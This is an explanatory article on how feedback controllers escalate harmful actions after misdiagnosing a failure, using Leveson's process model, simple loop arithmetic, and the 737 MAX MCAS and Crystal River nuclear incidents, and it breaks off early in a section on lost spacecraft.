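# When closed-loop automation escalates its actions because it has misdiagnosed a failure

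## How a feedback loop works and how a wrong diagnosis turns it against the system

Closed-loop automation is equipment or software that measures a system, acts on it, and then measures again to choose its next action. Thermostats, autopilots, pacemakers and the programs that restart crashed servers all work this way. Such automation copes well with disturbances its designers didn't foresee, because it responds to the deviation itself, often regardless of the cause. But when it misdiagnoses the system, its correction does the damage, and it can respond to that damage by correcting harder. The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off West Java in October 2018, the subject of the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Software on that aircraft pushed the nose down based on readings from a single, miscalibrated sensor,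 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

### Measure, compare, act, measure again

A water tank is the usual classroom example of a feedback loop. *Instrumentation and Control, Volume 2 of 2* (1992), a US Department of Energy training handbook, describes a storage tank with an adjustable supply valve in its part on *Process Controls*. An operator chooses the level the tank should hold, called the set point. A detector measures the actual level, and a controller (the device, program or agent that chooses the action) compares the two. In the simplest version, which *Process Controls* calls two-position control, the controller opens the valve fully when the level drops below the set point. Water runs in, and the controller shuts the valve once the measured level is back at the set point. A finer design opens the valve further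 for a larger shortfall. In both designs, information about the tank keeps returning to the controller, and this return path makes the arrangement a feedback loop, or closed loop.

A lawn sprinkler on a timer is an open-loop device. It has no return path, so it will water the lawn even in the rain. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that sense and act in the physical world, open-loop control suits repeatable conditions and movements too fast for a sensor to follow, but it cannot correct an error that appears only after the action has begun. Feedback can correct such an error, but it can also make a stable system unstable and carry sensor noise into the system, according to the summary of the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook.

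Feedback is negative when each action shrinks the deviation that prompted it, and positive when each action enlarges it. *How valve failure modes interact with controller actions and process loads*, a Control Global advice column for plant engineers, tells the two apart by counting the elements in the loop that turn an increase at their input into a decrease at their output. A corrective loop needs an odd number of these sign reversals. In the tank, a rising level makes the controller reduce its signal to the valve (one reversal), a smaller signal gives less flow (none), and less flow gives a lower level (none). If a technician fits a valve that closes where the old one opened and leaves the controller unchanged, the count becomes two. A rising level then opens the valve, and the tank floods even though every part works as specified.

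A loop can also control the wrong quantity perfectly. *Physical AI* gives the example of a position-controlled robot arm that crushes a fragile object. The arm reaches the commanded position precisely, but nothing in the loop measures contact force.

### Leveson's process model

In both the valve swap and the crushed object cases, the controller acts on a picture of the system that does not match the system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a general account of accidents on this mismatch. She introduced it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and developed it most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She calls the picture the process model. Every controller, human or automatic, needs one. A thermostat's model contains the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a few rules about how the temperature changes, while the model needed for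 air traffic control is enormous. Every process model includes the relations that should hold among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways the system can move from one state to another.

Leveson argues that many accidents, particularly in software-heavy systems, happen without the broken part that older safety engineering looked for. They happen when the controller's process model doesn't match the system's real state, and the controller issues commands that would have been fine if the model were correct. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft computer whose software worked as designed but disabled the landing thrusters while the craft was still in the air, because its process model showed the craft on the ground.

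The controller's model can differ from the actual state of the process in several ways. The model may be wrong from the start. A typing error in the tape that told the attitude-control software how to steer caused the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and its satellite. Each group involved in testing had assumed that some other group was running the software with the real tape. Feedback may also be wrong, missing or late, or the controller may update its model incorrectly from good feedback. More subtly, controllers never have the true values and must work them out from measurements. Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". An airborne collision-avoidance system, for example, works out the distance to another aircraft from the travel time of a radio message, and every such conversion can go wrong.

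Thomas labels the process model "beliefs", and Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, also describes controllers as acting on their beliefs about the current state. In most machines these beliefs are just a few numbers in memory, but the word fits a language model better. Safety engineers have begun to apply the scheme to such controllers. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kapravelos and Xu, 2026) applies the hazard analysis that grew out of Leveson's model to the workflows of AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the AI's understanding, acquired in training, of how the controlled process works. That definition is a little too narrow, because Leveson's also includes the present state of the process, which an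 agent infers from what its tools return while it works.

"Misdiagnosis" here means a mismatch in the part of the process model that represents whether anything is failing, what is failing, and why. The definition covers a thermostat with a wrong temperature in memory as well as an engineer with a wrong theory. A drawback of the word is that it seems to point to a culprit. Leveson holds that an accident has no single root cause, and that investigators should ask why the safeguards around the controller let the mismatch arise and take effect. A misdiagnosis is one step in an accident, and it usually follows from a decision that somebody made months or years earlier about how many sensors to fit or which tests to skip.

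### Four errors

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for the STPA hazard analysis method, lists the ways an unsafe command can arise. A controller may receive incorrect feedback, or it may misinterpret or ignore correct feedback. The feedback may arrive late or not exist, and the rule that turns the process model into an action may be flawed. Regrouping these causes into four errors helps explain escalation, because each error prevents the controller from detecting something different.

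The simplest kind of misdiagnosis starts when a sensor reports a false value and the controller uses it. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026) collects the standard names that engineers use for these sensor faults when diagnosing ventilation systems. A biased sensor is off by a constant amount, a drifting sensor moves gradually away from the true value, and a frozen sensor repeats the same value whatever happens.

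A controller can also draw a wrong inference from true readings. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. An aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, much as a car does, but the simulator software left this movement out. No instrument gave a false reading, but pilots who were waiting for the dip concluded that the aircraft had not yet stopped, so they pressed the brakes longer and harder than they needed to. Although the controllers here were people, the case shows the whole mechanism by which a missing cue leads to a wrong conclusion and then to more force.

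The third error is a correct diagnosis followed by a harmful remedy. Leveson's 2026 paper examines the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a change of catalyst and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone involved believed that the two substances did not react with each other. That had been true of an earlier version of the catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. The mixture reacted and gave off gas. Meanwhile, an automatic protection system correctly detected that the liquid in a separation vessel had passed its maximum level. It closed the route to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. No physical safeguard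 had failed up to that point.

The protection system at Moerdijk had an error in its model of what the remedy would do, which is not strictly a misdiagnosis. It is still an error in the process model in Leveson's sense, because that model includes the ways in which the system can change state. Such cases belong with misdiagnosis because they can lead to it. When a remedy makes things worse, the next measurements show the worsening, and a controller that attributes it to the original fault has then misdiagnosed the failure.

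Last, a controller that guards against bad sensors may reject a true reading as false. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated a ventilation controller that discards any carbon dioxide reading more than 800 parts per million away from the last valid one. This rule would also discard correct readings if the level did change that fast. Even with a mild filter that took the median of the last three readings, 6.31% of decisions in the simulation differed from those of a perfectly informed controller, up from 2.59%, with no meaningful gain in air quality or comfort.

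### Escalating, carrying on and failing to act

A controller escalates when it repeats, enlarges or spreads an action because the trouble persists or seems to persist. A misdiagnosis can have a terrible result without escalation, as with the lander, which shuts off its thrusters only once.

Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions into four kinds: a needed action is missing, a harmful one is given, the timing is wrong, or an action stops too soon or goes on too long. They subdivide harmful actions into those that are never safe in their context, those that are too large or too small, and those in the wrong direction. Escalation can involve any of these kinds, because it concerns how one action leads to the next. In the Moerdijk accident, only the operators escalated. The protection system closed the outlet and kept it closed. The process control system, which was set up for normal running,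 gave the operators little or no help during the restart and failed to act when temperature and pressure climbed to unsafe levels. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, concluded that the reactor was starting up too slowly, and added heat when it was already too hot.

One can distinguish escalation from persistence by asking what would have happened if the sign of trouble had gone away. The operators would presumably have stopped adding heat if they had seen the reactor warming quickly. Their action depended on the apparent trouble and grew with it.

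A controller that responds only in proportion to the present error may settle slightly off target, as FBSwiki notes, so engineers often add an integral term, which keeps increasing the action for as long as any error remains. In an example from *Process Controls*, the controller's output starts at 50% and climbs by 0.5% a second while the error lasts, so the valve is fully open after 100 seconds. Because an integral controller responds to an error's duration as well as its size, a long-lasting error can drive the valve to its end stop, where it stays. The growing action removes the last of the error when the reading is correct, but when the reading is false, the controller escalates as designed and stops only at the limit of its authority, meaning how far and how fast it can move the system before something stops it.

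### Offset, drift and runaway

How much harm a misdiagnosis does depends on what happens to the reading as the controller acts. In a minimal loop, let x be the system's true deviation from its target. At each step, the controller takes a reading of x and moves the system in the opposite direction by half of that reading, which corresponds to a gain k of 0.5. If the reading is accurate, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and continues toward zero.

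Suppose first that the sensor has a constant error b = 2, so that it reads x + 2. The system starts with nothing wrong, at x = 0. The reading is 2, so the controller moves the system to −1. The reading is now 1, and the next corrections bring x to −1.5 and then −1.75. Each correction changes x to 0.5x − 1, so the sequence settles at x = −2, where the two are equal. There the sensor reads zero and the controller stops acting. The system is left with an **offset** exactly the size of the sensor's error. Within limits, a higher gain gets the system there faster without increasing the offset. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in a machine that splits water with electric current. If the control law does not account for a sensor fault, the measured current converges to the set point but the true current does not.

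Suppose instead that the sensor has stuck at 2. The controller moves the system by −1, reads 2 again, and moves it by −1 again. After ten steps x is −10, and nothing inside the loop will stop it. This is called **drift** here, and it refers to the path of the system, whereas the ventilation engineers use the word for a sensor. *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019), a paper on spacecraft control, writes a stuck sensor as an added error equal to the stuck value minus the true one, which shows why the harm has no bound. The error grows from 2 to 12 over the ten steps because the system has moved and the reading has not. The harm therefore depends on how long the fault lasts. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, notes that a stuck sensor provides no closed-loop information, but that a system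 may tolerate the fault without much trouble if it is brief. In the example, one step of the fault moves x by only 1. Integral action makes x drift faster. If each correction were one unit larger than the last, x would be −55 after ten steps instead of −10.

In the third version the sensor is perfect, but the action works in the opposite direction to the one in the process model, as with the swapped valve. The correction should remove half the deviation but adds half instead, so each new x is 1.5 times the old one. A deviation of 1 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, and reaches 57.7 after ten steps and more than 3,300 after twenty. This is **runaway**, the pure form of positive feedback. When x is exactly 0, the controller makes no correction, so a loop wired the wrong way round can pass a test that never disturbs it.

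| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Size of the tenth action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (reads x + 2) | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.94 | −2.00 | 0.002 |
| Drift (stuck at 2) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −10 | 1 |
| Runaway (action reversed) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.59 | 57.7 | 19.2 |

The three cases differ most clearly in the last column. In an offset, the actions shrink toward zero. In drift, they repeat at the same size, and in runaway, each is 50% larger than the one before, so both drift and runaway count as escalation.

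A loop can run away even when its action is not reversed. *Physical AI* warns that negative feedback is not the same as stability. In the small loop, each step with a true reading multiplies x by 1 − k, which shrinks the deviation only while k is between 0 and 2. If the action is five times as strong as in the process model, the effective gain rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and each step multiplies x by −1.5. The system then swings from side to side, and after ten steps the deviation is again 57.7. Delayed readings have a similar effect, even if they were accurate when the sensor took them. If k is 0.5, the deviation starts at a steady 1, and the controller's readings are three steps old, x swings to −1.25, then to 1.5, then to −1.78, and the swings keep growing.

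The four errors do not correspond one-to-one with the three patterns. A false reading causes an offset if it still changes with the system, and drift if it does not. Rejecting true readings tends to cause drift, because a controller that rejects every new value and keeps the last accepted one behaves as if its sensor were stuck. A harmful remedy causes runaway if the controller responds to the result by repeating the remedy. A wrong inference can cause any of the three patterns.

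Real systems also have end stops and breaking points. A room with its heating stuck on will level off at some uncomfortable temperature, since a hotter room loses heat faster, whereas a tank with its valve stuck open overflows. The effect of an offset is limited, but the limit may lie beyond the system's breaking point. A system that breaks at −1.5 breaks on the second step of the offset example, long before the reading reaches zero. When the sensor's error is larger than the safety margin, an offset endangers the people on board just as drift does. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, notes that closed loops withstand noisy readings fairly well because they compensate for errors, but that the same compensation turns corrupted feedback into severe consequences.

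### Incidents as evidence

The incidents in the following sections were chosen because they went wrong. They can show step by step how a misdiagnosis escalates, often from recorded data. They can't show how often this happens, because a controller that misreads its system without causing harm leaves no accident report. Leveson and Thomas state that an unsafe control action does not always lead to a hazard, and that their method looks for the worst case. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that even when the physical facts of an accident are clear, judging their importance and selecting which events to consider is often subjective. After American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the inquiry identified 130 factors. An account that focuses on one misdiagnosis therefore leaves out many other factors.

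In Saad Saoud's ventilation study, by contrast, wrong decisions had little effect. The study simulates 20 zones of a building over 30 days, with a controller that boosts ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. It compares a controller that has imperfect sensors with one that has the true values, and includes a baseline with the same building and occupants but no boost. Under ordinary sensor error, the two controllers chose differently in 2.59% of decisions, with unnecessary boosts about as common as missed ones. Carbon dioxide exceeded the threshold 41.3% of the time with the true values and almost exactly as often with the imperfect sensors, compared with 48.2% with no boost. When Saad Saoud multiplied the sensor drift by eight, wrong decisions rose to 7.00%, but the differences in air quality, energy use and comfort stayed small.

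The building is synthetic, and its controller could do little harm. The errors were offsets, since the sensors still tracked the air in the room. The controller could only turn a fixed boost on or off, so a wrong reading could waste some electricity or leave a room stuffy for a quarter of an hour, but it could not make the controller increase the boost.

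## False instrument readings accepted as true: the Boeing 737 MAX and Crystal River

Unlike the simulated ventilation controller, Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that pushed down the nose of the Lion Air 737 MAX, could add each action to the one before. MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle determines whether the aircraft tends to climb or dive when nobody is holding the controls. Pilots call this adjustment trimming.

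### How MCAS worked

Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the air stops following the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which turn to line up with the airflow.

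The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, these engines would make the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing added MCAS to make the column feel heavier, which it does by moving the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot pulls. According to KNKT, Boeing also had a commercial reason, because pilots would not need simulator training to switch to the MAX if it handled like the older model.

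In the version that airlines flew until 2019, MCAS worked like this:

1. The aircraft has two flight control computers, which alternate from flight to flight, starting with the left one after every power-up. The active computer ran MCAS using only the vane on its own side.
2. MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack read higher than a threshold that varied with speed. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing.)
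3. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. The size of the command depended on the angle and the speed. The maximum, at low speed, was 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.
4. When the measured angle fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped at once. Five seconds after the pilot let go, it issued a new command if the angle still read high, starting from wherever the stabilizer then was.

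The last step made escalation possible. Boeing assumed that a pilot who started trimming would continue until the aircraft was back in balance, so each new MCAS command would start from neutral. A pilot who undid only half of a command left the aircraft more nose-heavy than before the command and also restarted MCAS. If the pilot had not trimmed at all, MCAS would have given one command and stopped. KNKT lists leaving the trim switches alone as one of three ways out of the situation, though a pilot seems unlikely to choose it while the nose is dropping.

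On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing also disabled this safeguard on the MAX while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October 2018, with 189 people on board. Its left vane read about 21 degrees higher than its right one. The left computer was active because this was the first flight of the day. It had also been active on the previous flight, so if the aircraft had stayed powered up overnight, the alternation rule would have made the right computer active, with its good vane.

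MCAS could not act until the crew retracted the flaps, about two minutes into the flight. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds, and the trim indicator fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units. (A unit is one degree, and zero is the nose-down end stop.) The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain had the flaps extended again and trimmed nose-up. Extending the flaps stopped MCAS from acting, but nothing in KNKT's account suggests that the crew realized this, and they retracted the flaps again at 6:25.

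For the next five minutes, the captain countered the MCAS commands as they came. Each command typically lasted about four seconds, and he trimmed back for about six. The trim indicator was usually above 5 units after his corrections, and the altitude fluctuated around 5,000 feet. At 6:30:48, 66 seconds before the recording ends, he asked the first officer to take over but did not mention how much trimming the aircraft needed.

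| Local time | MCAS, nose-down | First officer, nose-up | Trim setting (units) | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 6:31:53 | to the end | | | |

In these rows MCAS trims nose-down for 23 seconds before its last command, and the first officer trims nose-up for 10. MCAS also moved the stabilizer faster, because it used the higher of the two trim rates, while the pilots' switches use the lower one when the flaps are up. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms), while the certification rules allow 75 pounds for a short pull with both hands. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots after the flaps came up for the second time.

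In practice, this failure was a drift. The vane was biased rather than stuck, so in the simple loop it should have produced an offset, and the recording contains a hint of one. During the first dive, the left vane read 18 degrees and the right one −3, and the stall warning on the captain's side stopped for about 15 seconds. The false reading had dropped to an acceptable value because the aircraft was pointing at the ground. MCAS would also have stopped at a low enough reading, but only if the aircraft flew at an angle of attack some 21 degrees below the one at which MCAS was meant to activate. In anything like level flight, the reading stayed above the threshold, and MCAS repeated commands that were no larger at the end than at the beginning. It was therefore not a runaway in the sense used here, although pilots know the relevant checklist as "runaway stabilizer".

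### The evening before

The same fault had occurred the previous evening, when a different crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta and landed safely. An engineer had told the captain that the left vane was new. When the stall warning went off at take-off, the captain compared his display with the first officer's and the standby instrument, decided that his own was wrong, and handed control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold.

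The captain concluded that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used the cutout switches to disconnect its motor. A few minutes later he reconnected the motor, and the nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately. He disconnected the motor again, and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel all the way to Jakarta. Reconnecting the motor was risky, but it showed that the automatic trim was causing the dives, a fact that no cockpit instrument displayed.

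This crew found the solution after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, but didn't pass it on properly. The captain's entry in the aircraft's log mentioned disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stall warning, which had lasted about 96 minutes, or the cutout switches. He did write in a separate electronic report that the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, was running in the wrong direction. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

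At the time, the FAA concluded from the Denpasar flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the failure using existing procedures. The flight was weak evidence for this, because a third pilot was helping and the captain already knew about the new vane. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised version of the procedure as an interim measure.

### The three-second assumption

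The FAA's conclusion resembled an assumption Boeing had made years earlier. Boeing's safety analysis rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", the second-mildest of four categories. According to KNKT, a "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million. Meeting the stricter limit generally takes two sensors. Because of the milder rating, Boeing also did not have to carry out two further analyses. KNKT argues that one of them would have exposed the dependence on a single vane.

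In giving this rating, Boeing followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond to the unexpected movement within three seconds, first with the column and then by trimming until the force on it was gone. Boeing tested this in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer directly. It did not simulate a false vane reading, which would also have caused a stall warning and made the instruments disagree. MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016 Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but it never tested an unintended command of that size in the simulator. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim each one out.

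The recordings support only the first half of the assumption. Both Lion Air crews pulled on the column within two or three seconds, but they took longer to trim. On the accident flight, the captain first used the trim switches after ten seconds, and the next time after eight. Both crews often stopped trimming before the force on the column was gone. KNKT attributes this to the pilots reacting to the heavy column and not to MCAS. Their manuals did not mention MCAS, so they had no process model of it to act on.

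### What the alarms did to the diagnosis

A single false reading set off several warnings. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall, and it shook for most of the flight. The displays showed that the speed and altitude readings on the captain's and first officer's instruments didn't match. A light indicated a problem with the pressure system that gives the controls their feel. At one point, an automatic voice warned of low airspeed just as the air traffic controller was telling the crew that their ground speed was 322 knots.

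These warnings made the trouble look like an airspeed fault, so the captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer took almost four minutes to find it, and the crew could not finish it. One step required the aircraft to be stable and in trim, which MCAS made impossible. The same step counted speeds as unreliable only if they differed by more than 20 knots, and theirs differed by about 15. The first officer also asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the radar screen shows the altitude the aircraft transmits, so the answer was not an independent check. KNKT thinks the noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning, which was the best clue the crew had.

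A warning that the two vanes disagreed should also have appeared. Boeing intended it to be standard on every MAX, but the software displayed it only for the airlines, about 20% of them, that had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. The warning might not have saved the crew, because its checklist listed no action for them to take. It would probably have helped the engineers in Jakarta the night before. Working from the captain's log entry, they flushed air pressure lines and never measured the vane.

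### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the left vane read normally during the take-off run, but soon after lift-off its reading rose to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane showed 15.3. MCAS gave four nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabilizer. With an error that large, the loop could not have settled at any angle of attack a flying aircraft can reach, so this accident also fits drift.

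The Ethiopian crew followed the FAA's order by trimming against MCAS, going through the runaway stabilizer checklist and disconnecting the motor. They then could not trim by hand. Disconnecting the motor stops MCAS from adding to the imbalance but does not correct what has already built up. The FAA later required Boeing to analyse and test how much force it takes to turn the hand wheel at speeds up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

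Investigators agreed that MCAS had acted on a false reading but disagreed about its cause. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 attributed the reading to an electrical fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in the investigation, believed that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the vane. It also complained that the report did not cover the crew's performance thoroughly enough.

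### Design, maintenance and crew

*Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) reports that KNKT attributed the crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. All three contributed, but the evidence for each is different, and so are the implications.

The false reading originated in maintenance. The aircraft's original left vane had been failing intermittently in cold air, and the aircraft's computers had flagged its signal as invalid. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced it with a repaired vane. KNKT concluded that the repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated this vane by using a test instrument with a switch in the wrong position, which could shift both of the vane's outputs by the same amount. The computers accepted the replacement's wrong readings as valid. The engineer reported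 a satisfactory installation test but did not record the values, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. Boeing and US investigators later repeated the test with a deliberately misaligned vane, and the test detected the misalignment.

Some criticism of the crew is also justified. The first officer had documented difficulties in training with aircraft handling and with identifying the right checklist, and both recurred on the flight. The captain did not warn him about the trim when handing over control. Neither pilot declared an emergency, and the air traffic controller kept giving them new headings.

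Records from older 737s help to weigh these failures against the design. Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018, as KNKT reports them, contain 26 false or unexplained activations of the stall warning on models without MCAS. Eighteen of those flights turned back, four continued to their destination, three diverted, and KNKT could not establish what the crew decided in the last case. Faulty vanes caused most of these events, according to Boeing, and the crews presumably included some with weak training records. The size of the sensor error surely varied, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a false angle of attack was an unpleasant but manageable fault until Boeing connected the vane to the stabilizer. A design has to allow for vanes that sometimes fail and for crews that are slow to understand why. KNKT concluded that the MAX's design did not, and that the FAA had not supervised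 Boeing's certification work closely enough.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. In its review, the FAA identified three faults in the original MCAS, each with its own remedy.

The first fault was that MCAS relied on a single vane. It now receives readings from both vanes and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose that figure to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The errors on the two accident flights were much larger, at about 21 and 59 degrees.

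MCAS's repeated commands were a fault regardless of what the sensor did. The new version can give only one command each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Using the trim switches pauses that command but does not restart it from the beginning. The system resets only when the angle is low again.

The FAA also objected to how MCAS's authority was limited. The old limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each command, regardless of the stabilizer's position, so two uncorrected commands could be enough to move the stabilizer to its end stop. The new limit applies to the stabilizer's position, and MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the airplane's pitch with the column alone. Boeing had announced the same three changes in its response to KNKT's final report.

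Only the check between the vanes makes a misdiagnosis less likely. The limits on repetition and position restrict the damage if one happens anyway. It took all three faults to bring down Lion Air 610, and correcting any one of them would probably have kept the imbalance within what the crew could handle. The FAA also stopped assuming that pilots would react quickly, and required that safety after a stabilizer failure not depend on how fast the crew carries out a checklist. When Boeing and the FAA applied this rule to the rest of the system, they found another rare computer fault that could drive the stabilizer, and Boeing added a monitor that detects it and shuts the command down. The FAA was reviewing an aircraft that it had certified itself, although it invited other countries' regulators to examine the same data.

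### Crystal River

On the 737 MAX, false readings from one sensor affected one function, but at the Crystal River nuclear plant in Florida, a single electrical fault falsified many readings at once, and the control system acted on them in several places. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No.80-10* (1980), sent to plant operators ten days after the event, describes the sequence almost second by second.

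In a reactor of this type, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to two steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives a turbine. An automatic controller, called the integrated control system, keeps the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine in balance. It uses readings from the non-nuclear instruments, which measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows.

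At 2:23 p.m. on 26 February 1980, with the Crystal River reactor at full power, two bent connectors on a misaligned circuit card touched and short-circuited a 24-volt supply. About 70% of the instruments stopped working or became inaccurate, but many still gave nonzero readings. Three different temperature signals all settled at 570°F, which is believable for a running reactor, and the control system treated them as real measurements.

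| False signal | Action of the control system | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average coolant temperature falls to 570°F | Withdraws control rods to raise it | Reactor power rises to 103%, where a built-in limit stops it |
| Coolant leaving the core reads too cool, and its flow too low | Cuts the feedwater to both steam generators to almost nothing | The reactor loses its means of shedding heat |
| Steam pressure at the turbine reads too high | Opens the turbine valves slightly | The plant generates more electricity |

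Each response was reasonable given its input, but the two made no sense together. The control system raised the reactor's power because the coolant seemed too cool, and cut off the feedwater because the coolant seemed to carry too little heat to boil it. Pressure in the reactor rose, and 14 seconds after the short circuit it reached the level that triggers an automatic shutdown.

This was a simple case of drift, because the signals were stuck and no amount of rod movement could have raised the temperature reading to its target. The drift ended quickly because the control system's authority was limited, first by the cap on reactor power and then by a shutdown that did not depend on the failed signals. MCAS had no comparable limit before the stabilizer's end stop.

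The short circuit had also opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the coolant's pressure. The valve's circuit was designed to hold it open until the pressure fell, but the power failure had also disabled the release. The valve opened once and stayed open, so this was persistence rather than escalation. About two and a half minutes into the event, an alarm showed that the tank that collects the valve's discharge was filling up. The operators took this as proof that the valve was open and closed another valve behind it.

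By then the pressure had fallen far, and less than a minute later the emergency pumps started automatically, forcing about 1,100 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. With most of their instruments not working, the operators let the pumps run. The pressurizer filled completely, a safety valve opened, and about 43,000 gallons of reactor water ended up in the containment building. The NRC judged that the operators were right to keep the pumps running, because they did not have enough information to justify stopping them.

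Eleven months earlier, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had also faced a relief valve stuck open. They misread the situation and throttled their emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. In a comparison of the two events, the NRC noted that the Crystal River operators used new procedures to track how close the coolant was to boiling and to confirm that it was still circulating. These checks were needed because the coolant came within 8°F of boiling. When the operators could not tell whether they had too much water or too little, it made sense to keep pumping, because too much would mean an expensive cleanup but too little could destroy the core.

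According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the agency's staff were unsure after Three Mile Island whether the integrated control system might start such disturbances or make them worse, so they demanded an analysis of how it could fail. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, delivered one in August 1979. In November, a power failure at a similar reactor, Oconee Unit 3, cut off part of the input to the same kind of control system. The NRC then told plant operators to examine what would happen if they lost individual power supplies. Some answers were more detailed than others, and the NRC was still screening them when Crystal River lost its 24-volt supply.

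In April 1984, with Crystal River at 97% power, another power supply to the same family of instruments failed, and the instruments again sent false signals to the control system. The NRC reported that this time the operators identified the false readings immediately and controlled the plant with a second set of instruments that had its own power.

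## Wrong estimates inside the controller: three lost spacecraft

On the 737 MAX and at Crystal River, the false values came from instruments. Many controllers, however, act on the output of a state estimator, software that combines several measurements into a best guess of the system's condition. This guess can be badly wrong even when no instrument is broken. Wrong estimates led to the loss of the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi and the European Mars lander Schiaparelli in 2016, and of a Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace in 2023.

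### Combining a fast sensor with an accurate one

The Hitomi space telescope had to determine its attitude, or orientation, to within 3 arcseconds on two axes and 12 on the third. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) According to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the investigation of the loss by the Japanese space agency JAXA, the satellite used two kinds of sensor. Gyroscopes took 32 readings a second of how fast it was turning. A star tracker, a camera that works out attitude from the positions of stars, gave only four readings a second, and none while the Earth blocked its view.

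To get an angle from a gyroscope, the software integrates the measured rates by multiplying each one by the time since the previous measurement and adding up the results. A satellite turning at 0.1 degrees a second has turned 1 degree after 10 seconds. Errors add up in the same way, so if the gyroscope reads 0.01 degrees a second too high, the calculated angle is wrong by 0.1 degrees after 10 seconds and by 36 degrees after an hour.

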